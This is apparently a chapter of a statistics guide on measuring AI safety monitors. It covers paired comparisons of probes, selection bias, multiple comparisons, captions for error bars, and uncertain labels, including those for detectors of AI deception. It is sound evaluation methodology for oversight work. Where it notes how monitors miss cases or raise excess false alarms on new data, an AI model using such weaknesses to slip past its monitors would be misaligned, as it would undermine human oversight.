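With a probability of 0.0017, the most likely explanation is that the calibration and test data differ. The true probability is probably somewhat higher, because the calculation assumes independent cases, and AgentDojo cases share applications and user tasks. If false alarms cluster within a few tasks, large counts are more common than the beta-binomial distribution predicts. The test also doesn't show what changed. False alarms may be concentrated in one application. At the 5% limit, a monitor that used only visible text had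 an FPR of 2.7% overall but 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging application Slack. The Slack figure is weak evidence, because it comes from two false alarms in 14 cases and has a Wilson interval of 4% to 40%.

More calibration cases of the same kind would make the estimate of the threshold's FPR on the calibration population more precise, but its FPR on the new tasks could still be far above the limit. To certify an alarm for those tasks, a team would need harmless examples of them.

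## Comparing monitors and choosing the best one

Suppose the invented team trains a second probe, monitor B. The original, monitor A, catches 90 of the 100 harmful test conversations, and monitor B catches 84. Their Wilson intervals are 0.826 to 0.945 and 0.756 to 0.899. These overlap considerably, so a reader might conclude that the test results don't show which monitor is better.

Checking whether intervals overlap is a poor test of a difference, even when two monitors are evaluated on separate sets of conversations. Two symmetric 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the difference exceeds 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), which here is 0.131. But the standard error of a difference between independent estimates is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), so a difference of 0.093 would be significant at the 5% level. Monitors A and B were also evaluated on the same conversations, which lowers the threshold further, to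 about 0.061.

### The variance of a paired difference

For each harmful conversation, let a be 1 if monitor A flags it and 0 if not, and let b be the same for monitor B. The difference in recall is the average of a − b, which is 0.06. Its variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)=\frac{\text{Var}(a)+\text{Var}(b)-2\,\text{Cov}(a,b)}{n}.$$

The covariance is positive when both monitors tend to find the same conversations easy or hard. Both monitors caught 82 of the 100 conversations, A alone caught 8, B alone caught 2, and both missed the remaining 8. The covariance is 0.82 − 0.90 × 0.84 = 0.064. With variances of 0.090 and 0.134, the standard error is 0.031 and the 95% interval is 0.06 ± 0.061, or [−0.001, 0.121]. Without the covariance term, the half-width would be 0.093. To match the precision of the paired comparison with two independent tests, the team would need about 233 harmful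 conversations for each monitor.

There is a shortcut that needs only the conversations on which the monitors disagree. If A alone catches n_A of them and B alone catches n_B, then

$$\text{SE}=\frac1n\sqrt{n_A+n_B-\frac{(n_A-n_B)^2}{n}}.$$

The table shows three tests in which A catches 90 and B catches 84. Each monitor's Wilson interval is the same in all three tests, but the strength of the evidence for a difference between them varies. The p-values come from the exact McNemar test, explained below.

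| Only A catches | Only B catches | Paired 95% interval | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.013 to 0.107 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | −0.001 to 0.121 | 0.11 |
| 16 | 10 | −0.039 to 0.159 | 0.33 |

Miller recommends that papers publish paired differences with their standard errors and the correlation between the two sets of scores. A reader can use the correlation to work out the paired standard error from the separate ones. When a paper gives neither, the standard error of a single monitor's score is a rough substitute. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared language models in pairs on many benchmarks and found that the standard error of a paired difference is often close to that of a single model's score. The two are also close for the invented monitors (0.031 and 0.030), but Wang studied language models answering questions, and two probes could agree more or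 less often than two language models do.

If the conversations are related, the team can apply Miller's clustered formula to the differences. For example, if the 100 conversations were 20 scenarios in five versions each, and A's eight extra catches fell in two scenarios and B's two fell in a third, the standard error would rise from 0.031 to about 0.06.

### McNemar's test and the paired bootstrap

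McNemar's test ignores the 90 conversations on which the monitors agree. If the monitors have equal recall, each of the other ten is as likely to favour A as B, like the toss of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, is

$$2\times\frac{1+10+45}{2^{10}}=0.109.$$

This exact p-value is somewhat too high. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often several versions of the test find a difference that doesn't exist, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test did so 2.0% of the time on average and never more than 3.7%. They prefer the mid-p version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided p-value. It found false differences less than 5% of the time in every scenario and has more power than the exact test. For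 the invented monitors, the mid-p value is 0.065.

A normal approximation, z = (8 − 2)/√10 = 1.90, gives a p-value of 0.058. None of these values is below 0.05, and the choice of test should not decide what the team believes. The data lean towards A, but ten disagreements are not many. If the same proportions held in 200 conversations, the split would be 16 to 4 and the exact p-value would be 0.012.

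For AUROC or F1, the team can use a paired bootstrap. In each resample, the program computes the metric for both monitors on the same conversations and records the difference. For the difference in recall, this gives an interval of about 0.00 to 0.12. Drawing separate conversations for A and B would lose the benefit of pairing.

A difference in recall is weak evidence that one monitor is better unless their false-positive rates are also comparable. With a lower threshold, B would catch more harmful conversations but would also flag more harmless ones. The team should therefore run the same paired comparison on the 1,000 harmless conversations, or compare the monitors at the same false-positive limit.

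### Gao's paired differences

Gao compared monitors at common limits, each with its own locked threshold. The baseline used only text an observer could see, and the others used activations, alone or combined with the text features. Gao computed the differences in recall from 5,000 paired resamples, drawing whole medical specialties for the high-stakes inputs and whole requests for LASR.

| Setting | Compared with text only | Difference at 5% limit | Difference at 10% limit |
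|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes inputs | Activations and text | 0.265 (0.153 to 0.427) | 0.076 (−0.019 to 0.221) |
| High-stakes inputs | Activations | 0.123 (−0.039 to 0.363) | −0.020 (−0.152 to 0.170) |
| LASR | Activations and text | 0.106 (0.075 to 0.139) | 0.041 (0.012 to 0.069) |
| LASR | Activations | 0.106 (0.075 to 0.139) | 0.037 (0.008 to 0.065) |

On high-stakes inputs, the interval for the combined monitor's improvement excludes zero at the 5% limit and includes it at the 10% limit. This does not show that activations help only at the 5% limit, because the data are still compatible with an improvement of 0.2 at the 10% limit. Showing that the benefit shrinks would require an interval for the difference between the two improvements.

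The LASR result is firmer. The combined monitor also raised fewer false alarms than the text-only one at the 5% limit (2.4% against 4.7%), so a looser threshold doesn't explain its higher recall. Of the 969 test requests, 207 also appear in the training set. On the other 762, the differences were still 0.083 and 0.034, and both intervals were above zero.

On AgentDojo at the 10% limit, the combined and text-only monitors made identical decisions on all 38 positive cases. The paired bootstrap interval for the difference in recall is therefore zero to zero, because no resample can contain a disagreement. With no disagreements in 38 independent cases, the Wilson upper limit on the disagreement rate is 9.2%, so the two recalls could still differ by several percentage points.

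### Why the best of thirty looks too good

Teams usually try many monitors, varying the layer, seed or probe design, and report the one that did best. If they use the test set to choose it, its score on that set is biased upwards.

Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017), in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation*, give a short proof. Let m₁, …, m_k be the observed scores of k candidates, and suppose each is an unbiased estimate of a true score μ₁, …, μ_k. By Jensen's inequality,

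$$\mathbb{E}[\max(m_1,\dots,m_k)] \ge \max(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k).$$

On average, the winning observed score is at least as high as the best candidate's true score, because the winner is usually a good probe that also benefited from chance on these particular conversations.

If thirty probes all have a true recall of 0.90 and make independent errors on 100 harmful conversations, the best of them will catch 95.6 on average. In 51% of such comparisons, the best probe catches at least 96, which puts its Wilson interval entirely above 0.90. Its nominal 95% interval therefore contains the true recall only about 49% of the time.

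The table gives the expected excess, in standard errors, when all candidates are equally good and their scores are roughly normal. Real probes make many of the same errors, which reduces the bias.

| Candidates | Uncorrelated scores | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.09 | 0.49 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.44 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.79 |

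With an AUROC standard error of 0.015 and a correlation of 0.5, the best of thirty candidates would look about 0.022 better than it is. A larger test set reduces this bias by reducing the standard error. The bias disappears if one candidate is so much better than the rest that it would win on any test set.

### A layer chosen by its own score

Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, trained probes on language models that write code by repeatedly revising partly masked text (diffusion language models). The probes predict whether a program will pass its tests. In the follow-up experiments, Miglani and colleagues cross-validated a probe at each layer, kept all attempts at a problem in the same fold, and reported the highest AUROC across the layers. They state that they had no separate data for choosing the layer.

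For the model DiffuCoder, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.842 and the best of three measures of the model's own confidence had 0.838, based on 95 attempts at 19 problems. The choice of layer for the probe could easily have produced this lead of 0.004. For the model Qwen2.5-Coder, confidence had the higher AUROC, 0.703 to 0.677, even though the probe had the advantage of a chosen layer. Choosing the layer biases the comparison in favour of the probes, so removing that bias could only strengthen the paper's conclusion that probes offer no consistent advantage over confidence.

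Miglani and colleagues also disclose a separate flaw in this study's bootstrap. It draws problems with replacement but merges the repeats, so a problem drawn three times counts once. For an average over problems, this makes the intervals about a quarter too narrow. Miglani and colleagues rightly decline to claim significance from these intervals. A corrected analysis would resample the paired differences for whole problems and handle the choice of layer separately.

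### Three ways to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is to choose a monitor on a validation set and test only that one. This leaves less data for the test. If the team used half of its 100 harmful conversations to choose and the chosen probe caught 45 of the other 50, the Wilson interval would be 0.786 to 0.957. The test result also can't guide further choices, because a team that tries another layer after a disappointing result is using the test set as a validation set.

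Nested selection uses the data more efficiently. An outer cross-validation sets one fold aside, an inner cross-validation on the remaining folds picks the best design, and the outer fold measures the probe trained with that design. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested this on data that included sets with no real difference between the classes, where any apparent success is luck. (The nested method of Bates and colleagues, described earlier, has a similar structure but measures the uncertainty of a cross-validated error.)

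The outer folds may pick different designs, so the average describes the whole procedure of choosing and training. That is sensible to estimate when choosing between settings of one method, such as the strength of a penalty. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* expresses more reservations about using nested selection to choose between different classification methods, because the result is hard to interpret and takes a lot of computation. With five folds and thirty designs, the team would have to train 756 probes.

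Tsamardinos and colleagues avoid most of this training by repeating only the selection:

1. Cross-validate every design once and store its held-out scores for all conversations.
2. Draw conversations with replacement and find the design that does best on them.
3. Measure that design on the conversations the draw left out.
4. Repeat several hundred times, average the results, and take percentiles for an interval.

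The method requires training 151 probes, including the final one. Step 3 is essential because if the program measured the winner on the same conversations used to choose it, every resample would reproduce the bias. In experiments on real data, the intervals had about the stated coverage or somewhat more. For AUROC, the method pools scores from different folds, so it works only if those scores are on the same scale.

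### Choosing among 100 seeds

Kramár and colleagues chose each probe's seed by its validation loss, so the choice didn't inflate the test score. Compared with the seed with the median validation loss, the chosen seed reduced the weighted test error by only 0.008 on average across designs, and by 0.003 for the median design. Changing the design mattered far more. With median seeds, the best design had an error of 0.025, and the mean-pooled linear probe had an error of 0.064. The seed with the lowest test error was often much better than the chosen one. A team that picked its seed on the test set would have reported that lower error, but some of the apparent gain would have been luck.

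Other choices were less well separated from the test data. One of the best designs came from AlphaEvolve, an automated search that used some long-context data otherwise reserved for evaluation. Kramár and colleagues argue that this did little harm, because the design also did well with another model and other data. Those results are reasonable evidence that the design is good, but they don't show that its reported error is unbiased.

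To compare designs, they estimated how often one would beat another if they trained 100 new seeds of each and kept the seed with the lowest validation loss. The probe they selected for further experiments beat the linear baselines in every resample and an ordinary attention probe in more than 99.6% of them. It beat the AlphaEvolve design in 51%, which is no evidence of a difference. These percentages describe repeated training with the test prompts held fixed, so they don't give the probability that one design would win on new prompts.

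The error bars required a modified bootstrap. If the program resampled the 100 seeds, the one with the lowest validation loss would be present, and therefore chosen, in about 63% of resamples. Kramár and colleagues instead fit a smooth distribution to the pairs of validation and test losses. They draw a synthetic set of seeds from it, keep the one with the lowest validation loss, and record its test loss. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of 20,000 such values. Some bars extend almost entirely downwards from the plotted point, which means the chosen seed had a higher test loss than this procedure usually produces.

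For the prompted language model, the error bar is a Wald interval for a weighted sum of error rates. For the combination of a probe and a language model, the error bar adds the two uncertainties as if they were independent, although both classifiers were tested on the same prompts. None of these error bars can show whether a probe beats a language model. That would require a paired interval that resamples the prompts and, for a claim about the training procedure, the seeds.

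### Many comparisons at once

Testing every pair of monitors also raises the chance of a false positive. Four monitors make six pairs, and each test at the 5% level can give a false positive. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six tests gave a false positive in 19.2% of the simulations. The figure would have been 26% if the tests were independent, but tests that share models and questions tend to give false positives together.

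The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which brought the rate down to 4.2%. Holm's method gives the same protection with more power. It applies the Bonferroni cutoff to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser cutoff to each p-value after that, stopping at the first one that misses. In a comparison of six real models on 1,497 questions, Mandujano Reyes found 5 significant differences among 15 pairs without a correction and 3 with either method. Under another reasonable analysis, one of those three narrowly missed the cutoff, with a p-value of 0.0034 against 0.0033, so it would be unwise to rely on it heavily.

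Gao notes that the eight intervals in the paper's table above are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Five of them exclude zero. By a normal approximation, four of those five would still exclude zero after a Bonferroni correction for eight comparisons. The interval for the activation-only monitor on LASR at the 10% limit would then include zero.

Corrections of this kind don't remove selection bias from a score. If the team had picked monitor A from thirty candidates because it caught 90 of these 100 conversations, its six-point lead over B would be too large on average, and a stricter p-value threshold wouldn't change that estimate. The team would need new conversations to measure the lead without this bias.

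## Choosing and labelling error bars in figures about monitors

The invented team now has several defensible error bars for one probe. Its recall has a Wilson interval, its AUROC has a bootstrap interval, and retraining with other seeds gives a spread of scores. On a chart, each looks the same, a dot with a line through it, so the reader needs the caption to tell them apart.

### How researchers misread error bars

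In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia and colleagues (2005) tested how well published researchers read error bars. They invited people who had written for journals in psychology, behavioural neuroscience and medicine to a website that showed two means with error bars, and asked them to adjust the figure until they judged the difference to be just significant at the 5% level. From 473 responses, Belia and colleagues concluded that many leading researchers have severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to statistical significance. Many did not adequately distinguish confidence intervals from standard-error bars, or appreciate that it matters whether the two means are independent.

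Two monitors can differ significantly even when their 95% confidence intervals overlap, as the comparison of monitors A and B showed. If the bars show standard errors instead, the difference is significant only if there is a gap between them. For two large independent samples with equal standard errors, that gap must be at least about three quarters of one standard error. Neither rule works for monitors tested on the same conversations.

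The participants were volunteers from other fields, so the study doesn't show how common these mistakes are among people who read papers about probes. But those readers have many chances to make them, because some authors put standard errors after "±" and others put standard deviations, and almost all authors test several monitors on the same data.

*Error bars in experimental biology*, by Cumming, Fidler and Vaux, separates descriptive error bars, which show how spread out the data are, from inferential ones, which show how precisely the data estimate a true value. One of its figures shows samples of 3, 10 and 30 points with the same mean and standard deviation, and the range gets much longer as the sample grows. Bars that show the lowest and highest score over several seeds also tend to lengthen as runs are added. For normally distributed results, the range averages about 1.7 standard deviations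 with three runs and 3.1 with ten, so if two teams had equally variable probes, the one that did more training runs would seem to have the less stable probe.

### From the claim to the interval

In *Inference by Eye*, Cumming and Finch (2005) advise readers and authors to seek bars that relate directly to the effect of interest and to be sensitive to the experimental design. For a monitor, the easiest way to follow this advice is to write down the claim first, then ask what someone would have to sample again to check it.

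| Claim in the figure | What to resample | Method | Caption wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| This monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations of this kind | Harmful test conversations | Wilson interval | "95% Wilson interval for new conversations; probe and threshold fixed" |
| This probe has an AUROC of 0.95 | Harmful and harmless test conversations, within each class | Bootstrap, checked against DeLong | "95% bootstrap interval over test conversations; probe fixed" |
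| Probes trained this way have an average AUROC of 0.96 | Training runs and test conversations, with every run on the same conversations | Crossed bootstrap, or variances added by hand if runs are few | "95% interval over seeds and test conversations; training data fixed" |
| Monitor A catches more than monitor B | Test conversations, keeping both verdicts together | Paired interval for the difference | "Recall of A minus recall of B on the same conversations, with 95% paired interval" |
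| This monitor works on new scenarios | Whole scenarios with all their paraphrases | Cluster bootstrap, or Wilson with an effective sample size | "95% interval for new scenarios; probe fixed" |

The Wilson interval needs no resampling, because its formula already accounts for how results would vary across new samples of conversations. If the claim about a training recipe is meant to cover new training data, the team should also resample or replace the training sets. A less common procedure, such as Kramár and colleagues' choice of the best of 100 seeds, needs its own sentence in the caption. A figure comparing two monitors should plot the difference between them, with a line at zero. For monitors A and B, this would be a dot at 0.06 with a bar from −0.001 to 0.121, so readers wouldn't have to judge the overlap between two bars by eye.

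A team that plans to train only one more probe cares about that run, not about the average. *Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty* (2020) contrasts the usual 95% confidence interval, 1.96 standard errors to each side of a mean, with a 95% prediction interval for individual outcomes, 1.96 standard deviations to each side. The ten runs from the beginning of this subject had an average recall of 0.90, a standard deviation of 0.02 and a confidence interval of ±0.014. With only ten runs, the prediction interval needs the t multiplier and an allowance for the uncertain average:

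$$2.26 \times 0.02 \times \sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{10}} = 0.047.$$

So the next run's recall on the same test conversations should fall within 0.90 ± 0.047, a range more than three times as wide as the confidence interval. Either bar could be correct in a figure about training, but the caption "95% interval over 10 seeds" would fit both, so readers wouldn't know which one was plotted.

### What the caption must state

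NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has gradually asked authors for more detail about their error bars. In its checklist, NeurIPS (2022) asked only whether authors had reported any, giving variation across random seeds as an example. In its mandatory checklist, NeurIPS (2026) asks authors to state which factors of variability the bars capture, how they calculated the bars, what they assumed, and whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error. It also warns against symmetric bars that extend to impossible values, such as negative error rates.

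In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) considers the original question reasonable, because it is useful to know whether a randomised algorithm gives stable results, but criticises the additions as "statistics creep". His complaint has some merit for rules such as NeurIPS's preference for "2-sigma" bars over a stated 96% interval when authors haven't verified that errors are normal.

For a recall near 1, a 2-sigma bar is just a Wald interval. NeurIPS's request that authors name the factors of variability is worth keeping, because nobody can interpret a bar without that information. But its examples mostly concern repeated training, so an author with one frozen probe could conclude that there is nothing to report. NeurIPS also lets authors omit error bars that would take too much computation. That can justify leaving out seed spread, but not a test-sampling interval, which needs only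 the stored scores.

For a figure about a monitor, the caption should give:

- the metric, and its unit if alarms count per task
- the type of interval and its level
- what varied and what stayed fixed
- the numbers of positives, negatives, clusters and training runs
- the source of the threshold, if the metric uses one

Suppose the team's draft plots recall and FPR with the caption "Error bars show 95% CI". A complete version would be:

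> The figure shows recall (90 of 100 harmful conversations) and false-positive rate (10 of 1,000 harmless conversations) for one trained probe. We set the threshold on separate validation data. The error bars are 95% Wilson intervals for these rates on new, independent conversations of the same kind, with the probe, threshold and labels held fixed.

If the harmful conversations were 20 scenarios in five paraphrases each, with the correlation of 0.3 used before, the part about recall would change:

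> This figure shows recall on 100 harmful conversations from 20 scenarios. The error bar is a 95% Wilson interval for new scenarios (0.77 to 0.96), calculated with an effective sample size of 40.

NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages, including figures, so authors have a reason to keep captions short. If the methods section explains the threshold and the labels, the caption "95% Wilson intervals over test conversations (100 harmful, 1,000 harmless); one fixed probe" is enough.

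### Drawing asymmetric intervals and seed points

The Wilson interval for a recall of 0.90 extends 0.074 below the dot and 0.045 above it. Some plotting software, including Matplotlib, takes these two distances as input, not the limits. An author who averages the distances into ±0.06 gets a bar from 0.84 to 0.96, which is almost exactly the Wald interval. In a table, "0.90 (0.826–0.945)" preserves the asymmetry.

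A perfect score needs a one-sided bar, which for 30 detections out of 30 extends 0.114 downwards. A false alarm rate of zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis, so the team could mark the upper limit of 0.38% and draw an arrow down from it.

Seed results are easiest to read as individual points. Take the three runs with AUROCs of 0.95, 0.96 and 0.97, and suppose the team had decided before the test to deploy the first. The figure could show three small dots and, beside them, a larger dot at 0.95 with its test-sampling interval:

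> The small dots show three probes that differ only in their training seed, tested on the same 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless conversations. The large dot shows the deployed probe, with a 95% interval for new conversations (0.911 to 0.973). The bar does not include variation between seeds.

A figure can show three runs as three dots, which take no more room than an error bar and let the reader see how few runs there were. McKenzie and colleagues drew error bars from three runs, and a reader couldn't tell from the bars alone that there weren't thirty.

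### Bands around layer curves

Papers about probes often plot AUROC against layer, with a shaded band around the curve. A band that joins separate 95% intervals is pointwise, meaning it has 95% coverage at a layer chosen in advance, but not for the whole curve. A 32-layer model gives 33 intervals if the plot includes the input embedding. If their errors were independent, at least one interval would miss its true value in 82% of repetitions. Every layer's probe is tested on the same conversations, so the errors are correlated and the real figure is lower.

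A simultaneous band is meant to contain the whole curve in 95% of repetitions. The bootstrap can produce one:

1. Resample the test conversations and compute the AUROC at every layer on that resample.
2. At each layer, divide the distance from the observed AUROC by the layer's bootstrap standard error. Keep the largest result.
3. Repeat thousands of times and use the 95th percentile of these largest results in place of 1.96.

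The multiplier would be about 3.2 for 33 independent layers and 1.96 if all layers moved together. (Like any symmetric interval, this band works poorly for AUROCs near 1.)

A pointwise band is fine if it is labelled as pointwise in the caption. It doesn't establish that the signal peaks at layer 14, since the neighbouring layers may be just as good. To support that claim, the team could record the best layer in every resample and report how often each layer is the best.

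### Error bars in four recent papers

Aiersilan (2026) trained probes at every layer to tell true answers from false ones in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*. In the plot of AUROC by layer for Llama-3.1-8B on the TruthfulQA benchmark, Aiersilan clearly labels the band around the curve as the standard deviation over three seeds. Near the peak, the AUROC is about 0.914 and the standard deviation is below 0.005.

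The test set is 20% of the 400 answers, or about 40 true and 40 false. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the test-sampling standard error is about 0.033, and a Wilson-type interval would run from 0.83 to 0.96. If the three runs share a test split, the band includes none of this sampling error. Aiersilan also picks the best layer by its average AUROC over the seeds, which probably overstates the peak slightly. The main comparison holds despite these problems, because the best probe beats the best sampling-based detector by at least 0.367 in every setting, but small differences between layers are much less certain.

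Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, handles layer curves more carefully. Lu asked language models questions, then asked each model whether its own answer was correct. Lu tested probes on answers the model had misjudged, to find out whether they track actual correctness or the model's judgement. The bands are 95% bootstrap intervals computed by resampling whole questions, and Lu describes them in the captions as "conditional on the fitted source direction", meaning that the trained probe stays fixed during resampling.

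For the main results on transfer between subjects, Lu also resamples the training questions and refits the probe each time. The AUROC is averaged over a fixed range of layers, from 40% to 80% of the model's depth, so nobody has to pick the peak layer. The curves omit only the number of clusters, which here are questions. Each panel gives the number of answers, but a question can contribute two, so 249 answers could come from as few as 125 questions.

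Bakker and Louizos tested whether a probe trained on one language model still works on another. They report, for example, an AUROC of 86.4 ± 4.6% on the safety dataset BeaverTails, and their table captions label the second number as a standard error over three seeds. A reader who mistook it for a 95% interval would think the interval runs from 82% to 91%. With three seeds, the t multiplier is 4.30, so the 95% interval would be about ±20 points and extend past the maximum AUROC of 100%.

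Bakker and Louizos also tested three newer models. For two of them, the BeaverTails results are even less certain, with AUROCs of 63.0 ± 7.5 for Gemma-3-12B and 57.5 ± 12.6 for GPT-OSS-20B. They report that only 1.0% to 4.8% of the three models' completions are unsafe, which is roughly 2 to 10 positives in a test set of 200. For an AUROC of 0.575, test sampling alone would give a standard error of about 0.10 to 0.21, and testing more seeds on the same completions couldn't reduce it. The number of positives should therefore appear next to each result.

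Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Not the Same Protector*, 2026) studied chatbots, not probes, but their intervals raise the same issue. They gave four models one account of an injury after a fight, 30 times in each of three conditions, and recorded whether the replies offered certain kinds of protection. When the models received the account through an API, none of the 30 replies from any model asked whether the user was safe, so the Wilson interval for each model is 0% to 11.4%. They state that the intervals describe variation within a condition and can't support conclusions about other scenarios, because they tested only one.

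That limitation is correct, but it appears in an appendix, away from the main results. The 30 replies in the programming-interface condition also came from two recordings, with 15 calls each, so they may not be independent for every purpose. For a claim about other speakers, they could amount to as few as two observations, and the upper limit for zero out of two is 66%.

### When the labels are uncertain

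None of these intervals accounts for labelling errors. Each bootstrap resample keeps the conversations' original labels, and the Wilson formula uses counts based on those labels.

Suppose someone rereads the invented team's 10 false alarms and finds that three of the conversations were harmful. The test now has 103 harmful conversations, of which the probe caught 93, and 997 harmless ones, of which it flagged seven. Recall barely changes, but the FPR falls by 30%. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful, the estimated precision in real traffic would rise from about 8% to 11%.

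This correction is one-sided, because the reviewer looked only at conversations that counted against the probe. The 990 unflagged conversations may also contain harmful ones. If there were ten, they would all be misses:

| Labels | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.900 (0.826–0.945) | 1.0% (0.54%–1.83%) |
| Three false alarms relabelled | 0.903 (0.830–0.946) | 0.70% (0.34%–1.44%) |
| Ten unflagged conversations relabelled as well | 0.823 (0.742–0.882) | 0.71% (0.34%–1.46%) |

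The last recall is below the entire original interval. A fairer review would include a random sample of unflagged conversations and not show the reviewer which ones the probe had flagged. If the team reviewed 200 of the 990 and found two harmful ones, the Wilson interval for that share would correspond to roughly 3 to 35 hidden misses. Recall on this test set could then be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.88, and that range doesn't include the uncertainty from sampling new conversations.

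For some monitors, even a careful reviewer may not know the right label for an example. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers don't yet have the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, by which they mean systematic attempts to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may only be carrying out a learned response, and a model told to play a deceptive character may only be following instructions. A prompt can also sometimes change what a model seems to believe, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may be honest.

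Collecting more data would not correct such labels. If role-play doesn't count as deception, every role-play example has the wrong label, and doubling the test set would make the interval about 30% narrower around the wrong quantity. Smith and colleagues consider several workarounds, such as labelling statements the model believes to be false without trying to establish intent. They expect these to help but not to be enough.

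An author can at least name what the labels record. The data can support a claim about "recall on replies to an instruction to lie" but may not support one about "recall on deception". When two definitions are reasonable, the figure should show a result for each.

Even with accurate labels, a probe may respond to something other than correctness. In Lu's tests, probes built only from correct and incorrect answers tracked the model's assessment of its answer in all eight comparisons between subjects. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because the model's assessment is usually right.

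### Separate results for separate datasets

A change in the data or in the monitored model can move a score by much more than the width of any of these bars. Bakker and Louizos trained probes to predict whether a model's solution to a mathematics problem would be correct. The probes had an AUROC of 78.0 ± 0.5 when transferred between models in the original group, but only 52.4 ± 0.5, close to guessing, when transferred to GPT-OSS-20B. Probes trained on GPT-OSS-20B itself reached about 78.5, so the transferred probes failed to use information that was available.

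Two dots, each with its own narrow interval, give the reader more information than a single wide bar from 52 to 78 around an average of 65. An operator can look for the case that most resembles the planned deployment. Neither result lies near the middle of the wide bar, and the bar would have no known coverage because nobody drew the two cases at random from a list of possible models.

Averages can also hide which case failed. On TruthfulQA, transferred probes averaged 73.1, compared with 89.1 for probes tested on the model they were trained on. Most of the gap came from Llama-3.2-3B, on which every transferred probe was near chance. When both the model and the dataset changed, the AUROC also depended on the direction of transfer. It was 65.1 from BeaverTails to Toxic-chat and 79.6 in the other direction.

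A wide bar, such as the prediction interval for a new dataset described earlier, makes sense when a team has many datasets and can treat them as a sample of the ones it will meet. With two or five convenient benchmarks, the team should plot each one separately, with its own counts and interval. These intervals still cover only the populations tested. Gao's threshold, for example, had a false-alarm rate on new tasks well above the certified limit. The text beside the figure should therefore list the important conditions that the team did not test, such as other languages or very long conversations.
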